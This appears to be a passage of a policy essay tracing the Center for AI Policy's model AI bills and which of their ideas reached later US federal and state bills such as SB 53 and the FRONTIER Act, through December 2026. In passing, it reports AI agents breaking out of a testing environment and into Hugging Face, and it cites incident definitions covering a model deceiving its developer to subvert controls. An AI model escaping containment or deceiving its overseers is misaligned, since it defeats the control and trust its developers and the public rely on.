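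The Center's tax status made fundraising harder. It could lobby freely, but donors couldn't deduct their gifts, and many foundations don't give to groups of that kind. Tax status can't explain the sudden fall, because the same rules had applied in 2024. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected, without being confident, that large funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. The reader also named a counterexample, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded the Center.

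The ambitious drafts probably didn't cause the collapse directly. Donors were still generous in the months after the Center released the first draft, and most of the refusals must have come before the second. The Center announced its closure for lack of funding soon after Green-Lowe's appeal. Kraus had some hope that new donations might revive it, but they didn't.

### Asking for much or little

People who wanted strong AI laws disagreed about whether the 2024 draft had helped them. They argued largely about the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable. Supporters hoped that a serious proposal outside that range would make smaller ones look moderate. Zvi thought the chances of a framework like the draft's had gone up considerably. Jules Robins hoped the draft would at least shift the window, but wasn't confident that Congress would consider it as a starting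 point.

Opponents tried to use the draft against AI regulation. Neil Chilson wrote that it should "SLAM the Overton window shut." The political writer Jeremiah Johnson called the draft incompetent and predicted that it would only hurt the cause of regulation. Zvi suspected that Johnson was trying to bring this about by predicting it. The acquaintance who read the bill for Zvi praised its drafting, but a well-drafted bill can still frighten legislators.

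Some people on the Center's side shared Johnson's worry. On launch day, one of them wrote online that promoting a bill without any supporters made AI governance look bad and might narrow the debate, though the writer also called it a "high-integrity action". In a separate discussion of strategy, another argued that effective groups in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. An extreme proposal can also make a group's other ideas look unreasonable to staff who have only minutes to judge them, and can provoke opponents who might otherwise have ignored the subject.

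The research that supporters cite doesn't settle this. A high opening demand often raises the final figure in a negotiation, but it works best when both sides want a deal, and Congress can choose to pass nothing. Supporters also point to studies of radical groups within social movements. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical faction increased support for a moderate one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical demands. The Center made large demands by polite methods, so the finding is little evidence for its approach.

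The Center's own record is evidence against the strongest form of the credibility worry, that the draft made the Center look ridiculous. Its meetings became more frequent after the launch, though it also had more staff to hold them. Five months later, the House Science Committee listed the Center as a supporter, which it would have had no reason to do if the draft had discredited the group.

The Center also endorsed a more modest bill, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers, so that terrorists couldn't order the parts of a biological weapon. Green-Lowe thought the bill fairly uncontroversial, but it failed to pass too. A tracker of selected AI topics by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law as of August 2026, the Take It Down Act, on intimate images posted without consent. When Congress passes so little,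 even a modest request may fail, and then its main benefit is a better relationship with the offices involved.

Green-Lowe told people who preferred modest bills that other groups, such as ARI, were already working on them, while few were willing to ask openly for binding rules. A reader of his appeal added that advocates who gain access by hiding what they want may find that nobody listens when they finally say it. This is a good reason to publish an ambitious draft, but it doesn't require publishing one without a sponsor. Green-Lowe later advised advocates to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties, a test his own draft would have failed. ControlAI spent nearly two years gathering political support in Britain before its bill reached Parliament. The Center could have kept its text just as ambitious and delayed the launch until at least one member of Congress was willing to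 stand beside Green-Lowe.

He didn't expect Congress to pass the draft soon. His main plan was to have a text and a network of contacts ready for a crisis like the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to the Patriot Act, or the financial crisis of 2008, which led to new banking laws. He thought advocates had wasted a similar chance in the spring of 2023, when AI researchers' warnings alarmed Congress but the safety movement had no concrete policy to offer. The plan also needed people to explain the draft to worried staff and adapt it to the crisis. The Center had been closed for about a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

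## Which ideas reached introduced bills

In the week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress filed two bills that would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system. The Center for AI Policy had proposed a similar power in 2024. That similarity is weak evidence that the bills drew on the Center's proposal until someone has looked for other sources, because people who worry about the same danger often propose the same remedy.

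Shared wording is the best evidence of influence, provided the wording is unusual. Any drafter might write "catastrophic harm", but two drafters are unlikely to independently choose the same odd list in the same order. A sponsor's or drafter's statement about where a text came from also helps, though campaign groups have a reason to claim credit and members of Congress have little reason to share it. Dates can rule out influence when the supposed source was written later, but they can't prove it. If an idea was already in circulation, a senator could have got it from another source.

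### The Center's provisions

Licensing had been proposed before the Center for AI Policy opened in June 2023. OpenAI openly advocated it that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and in May its chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican. In September 2023, six months before the Center's 2024 draft went online, the two senators published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced models and injured people could sue. Their Risk Evaluation Act called for recommendations on licensing in 2025, two years after they had proposed it themselves.

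The dates are closer for S. 5616, whose framework Romney and three other senators published on 16 April 2024, a week after the Center launched its draft. Their offices had probably started work before the launch, since four offices would struggle to agree on a framework in a week. The draft may still have reached some of them, because it had been online since March and the Center was meeting staff. But S. 5616 has none of the Center's tiers, and its threshold and data centre wording go back to President Biden's 2023 order.

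The Center's liability rules also have weak links to later bills. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, describes a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users. In 2022, Blackburn and Blumenthal had introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which put a duty of care on online platforms. Her AI proposal is closer to that bill than to the Center's draft, which also protected people who weren't users, such as the neighbours in the warehouse fire.

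The timing makes it more plausible that the Center influenced whistleblower legislation. Its draft, which would have protected employees who reported legal but dangerous acts, came two months before the June 2024 open letter that made the subject prominent and a year before Grassley filed his bill. But California's SB 1047 also proposed protections for AI workers in those months, and Grassley has written whistleblower laws since the 1980s.

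The Center's 2025 draft most resembles the FRONTIER Act in its provisions for private auditing, but other sources for that idea are more likely. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators for AI in 2019. Fathom, a nonprofit, backed a California bill along these lines in early 2025 and has promoted the scheme under the name "independent verification organizations", the term used in the federal bill. Fathom's chief executive welcomes a "competitive market of independent verifiers" in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill compiled by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

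The Center's draft and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of $1 billion in spending, the draft for its exemption and the bill for its middle tier. This is the closest match between a figure in the Center's drafts and one in an introduced bill. It is weak evidence that the bill borrowed from the draft, because $1 billion is a round number and the bill counts spending over three years and includes more than training.

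The sponsors pointed to events to explain the emergency powers in section 8. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". That breach explains her support for the bill better than it explains section 8, which is too detailed to have been written in the day between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and the House text's date of 22 July. The June order against Fable 5 more likely prompted the section.

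The other bill filed that week, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says it might not have covered the breach, since it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company hasn't offered to others. The bill's cost threshold is $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. SB 1047 used the same sum, also at market cloud prices, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. These similarities are more specific than anything linking the bill to the Center.

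### The route through the states

In California, an outside organisation can officially sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the bill or helped write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The first two groups campaign on AI, while the third works mainly on economic policy. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

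Safety groups may have drafted the other two state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but this is unproven. Assembly member Alex Bores, who trained as a computer scientist, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Encode and other safety groups campaigned for it, but that doesn't show they drafted it, and New York has no equivalent of California's official outside sponsors. Illinois records who supported a bill in committee, which doesn't show who wrote SB 315.

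SB 1047 would have required much more than the laws that followed it. CSIS notes that it placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and calls its shutdown requirement one of its most controversial parts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report on frontier AI policy. The report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency. In July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Until then, the bill had mainly covered whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster. Newsom signed it in September.

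New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York has a shutdown requirement. Outside audits were removed from the RAISE Act before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. They were added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final vote. Illinois kept them.

CSIS concludes that the heaviest state bills failed and that modest ones resembling industry practice became law. These laws asked for relatively little, since 20 leading AI companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, among other things, when they signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. A law can still make such promises binding, with fines for violations, and cover companies that never made them. The passage of these modest laws doesn't show that the safety groups got from SB 53 what they had wanted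 from SB 1047.

Bills with light requirements can also fail. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286, a Utah bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia on published safety plans and incident reports, cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

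### California's wording in the federal bill

The best evidence of shared wording is in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk has the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act's, and the same three ways for a model to cause them. Both list the same four crimes a model might commit without meaningful human oversight: murder, assault, extortion and theft. Their exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute also match.

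The terms "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework" and "critical safety incident" also appear in both. Both count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Independent drafters would not produce all these similarities. Rep. Trahan's office also names SB 53 among the laws that the bill's preemption clause targets, so the sponsors must have read it.

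This is the clearest route from safety groups' work to an introduced federal bill. It is somewhat uncertain how much of the wording the groups wrote. Wiener's staff, the governor's negotiators and AI companies all shaped SB 53 or had a chance to, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

The table rates the evidence for the Center's drafts and names the better candidate.

| Provision | Introduced counterpart | Evidence for the Center's drafts | Better candidate |
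|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Review in S. 5616; approval in the Sanders–Casar bill | Weak | Altman and the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 |
| New AI office | Under secretaries in S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act; Sanders–Casar department | Weak | The same framework's oversight body |
| Computing threshold of 10^24 | None; bills use higher figures | None | Biden's order for 10^26 |
| Chip and data centre rules | S. 5616; Chip Security Act | Weak | Biden's order; export controls |
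| Private auditors | FRONTIER Act | Weak | Fathom for verifiers; state bills for yearly audits |
| Liability | AI LEAD Act | Weak | Product liability law |
| Whistleblowers | Grassley's bill | Weak, though the dates fit | Grassley's earlier laws |
| Emergency powers | FRONTIER Act; AI Kill Switch Act | Weak | The Fable 5 order; SB 1047 |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | FRONTIER Act | None | SB 53: strong |
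| Ban on superintelligence | Sobel's bill in Britain; Sanders–Casar bill | None | ControlAI: strong in Britain, unproven in Congress |

The Center may still have had some effect. An office could have taken a phrase from it in a meeting without leaving a record, and the Center's own claims of edits to other bills may be true. But if its drafts had been a main source, some of their unusual features, such as the 80% benchmark trigger or the panels of judges, should have appeared in an introduced bill, and none did. Even the Sanders–Casar pause, the harshest proposal in Congress, starts at the European Union's figure of 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

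### Seven weeks of comments

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of 4 June 2026, combined frameworks and incident reports like California's with licensed verifiers and a stronger CAISI. It also included a three-year block on state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group immediately objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

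Trahan's office says the sponsors revised the Commerce sections over seven weeks of feedback, narrowing the preemption of state law and sharpening the rules on audits and reporting. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored both California bills, called the result "meaningfully better" and credited the sponsors with taking comments seriously. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing, wrote that the new text incorporated much of the feedback on the draft.

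A sponsor's statement, the groups' statements, the dates and a visible change in the text are all consistent, which is better evidence than any available for the Center's model bills. But the release is a selection of supportive quotations and doesn't link specific clauses to specific groups, and other people were also commenting. The revised bill requires far fewer companies to hire a licensed verifier than the June draft did, a change that a group campaigning for stronger audits is unlikely to have requested.

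Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group behind one of the blueprints below, was more critical of the bill. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and lets developers decide whether to release a risky model. ARI credits the bill with giving the government a way to halt a deployment, but developers would not need approval before a release, which the Center's permits would have required.

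### The price in state law

Above all, technology companies want a federal bill to preempt state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It estimates that federal preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue. That figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI, so it is not much use. The complaint about conflicting state rules is more serious. At a panel on 1 December, the association's president, Matt Schruers, said these conflicts burden small businesses most, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

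That argument hardly applies to frontier safety laws, which exempt small businesses or give them few duties. The companies covered could easily afford to file similar reports in three states. A stronger reason for a single rule is that states might require incompatible things of the same model.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | AI laws generally | 10 years; the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 |
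| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing frontier models | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obligations on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Text not yet published |

In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court against other state measures. Fiefia signed the letter and was still criticizing the freeze in December ("Three years is a lifetime in AI"), although by then the introduced bill had replaced it with a clause that covers fewer subjects but never expires. The new clause preserves general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules on their own purchases.

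The clause forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations". Read alone, "new" might exempt existing laws. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so they evidently meant the clause to reach further and should have said so in its text. If a company tried to use the clause to escape California's SB 53, it would cite the summary and the state would cite the text.

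ARI's president, Brad Carson, warned that state laws would lose force immediately while the federal market for private verifiers took years to develop. No state requires a licensed verifier, so that delay wouldn't remove any existing protection. However, the Under Secretary may not finish the minimum standards for safety frameworks on time, which would leave a real gap. AVERI wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, which would prevent that gap with little burden on anyone.

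On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that makes federal law a floor, so stronger state laws would survive. If federal law gave a developer 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour limit, which the July text would have preempted. A state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower list of incidents would be harder to classify. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law is more protective. The revised text should require courts to compare the laws one duty at a time, which would be easier than ranking whole statutes.

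A floor gives the industry much less of what it wants from a federal law. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair in November, has said he would reject any bill that makes the federal standard a ceiling. The sponsors may therefore need to give companies another reason to support the bill.

### Three blueprints from mid-2026

By the summer of 2026, some of the Center's ideas had reappeared in proposals from richer and better-connected organisations. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal law. ARI's paper is also a blueprint, and none of the four is a model bill. ARI writes that its position on any final proposal will depend on the statutory language, which its blueprint doesn't include.

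The proposals differ most on what happens when a government test goes badly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency had the staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

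ARI would have the government set minimum safety standards that could be raised but never lowered. Each developer's framework would have to state the conditions for stopping, and ARI wants a halt whenever a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. In an emergency, a senior official could immediately stop development or recall a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This limit is much shorter than the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, and it addresses most of the complaints critics made about the Center's emergency powers.

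Anthropic's proposal goes further than either. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it would let the government block a deployment. Of the three, it is the closest to the Center's permits, which Anthropic itself would have to apply for. A year earlier, Anthropic had recommended much less to legislators. CSIS describes its 2025 framework as mainly disclosure duties for the largest developers, with no requirement to secure model weights. OpenAI moved the other way, from advocating licences in 2023 to proposing an evaluator without a veto in 2026.

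Nothing suggests that Anthropic took the idea from the Center. Critics could argue that a rich company would benefit from a permit system that newcomers would struggle to satisfy, and they could have made the same argument about OpenAI in 2023. Still, a congressional office that dismissed permits as an activist's idea in 2024 would have had to respond to a leading developer's support for them in 2026.

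OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism". Congress would adopt the core provisions shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws, add to them, and then preempt state rules on the same risks. ARI would let states go further, and would let a company satisfy a state requirement by meeting a federal one that covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. ARI's whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

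OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, two days before the Great American AI Act draft. The two have much in common, including a stronger CAISI and independent audits. The draft's sponsors can't have written 269 pages in two days, so the blueprint didn't inspire it, though OpenAI may have spoken to the sponsors earlier. Both could have drawn on the state laws, and OpenAI says it built on them.

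OpenAI and ARI both pay close attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. ARI proposes that developers report confidentially each quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated, and report any material change within four business days. By November the idea had reached Trahan's office, whose revision would add disclosure and audit requirements on the subject, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. ARI and OpenAI had both published before then, so either could have influenced the revision, but neither can claim sole credit.

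### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act did not leave committee. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of its original sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

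After the elections, Obernolte said House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress opened on 3 January, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The article describes a statutory CAISI with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, provisions that come from the June draft. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, so Obernolte may have meant that testing body and not the duties on developers.

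In the same weeks, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act and was drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set minimum federal standards. Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, agreed to chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose members plan to help write AI bills. Trahan had not released her revised text by 29 November.
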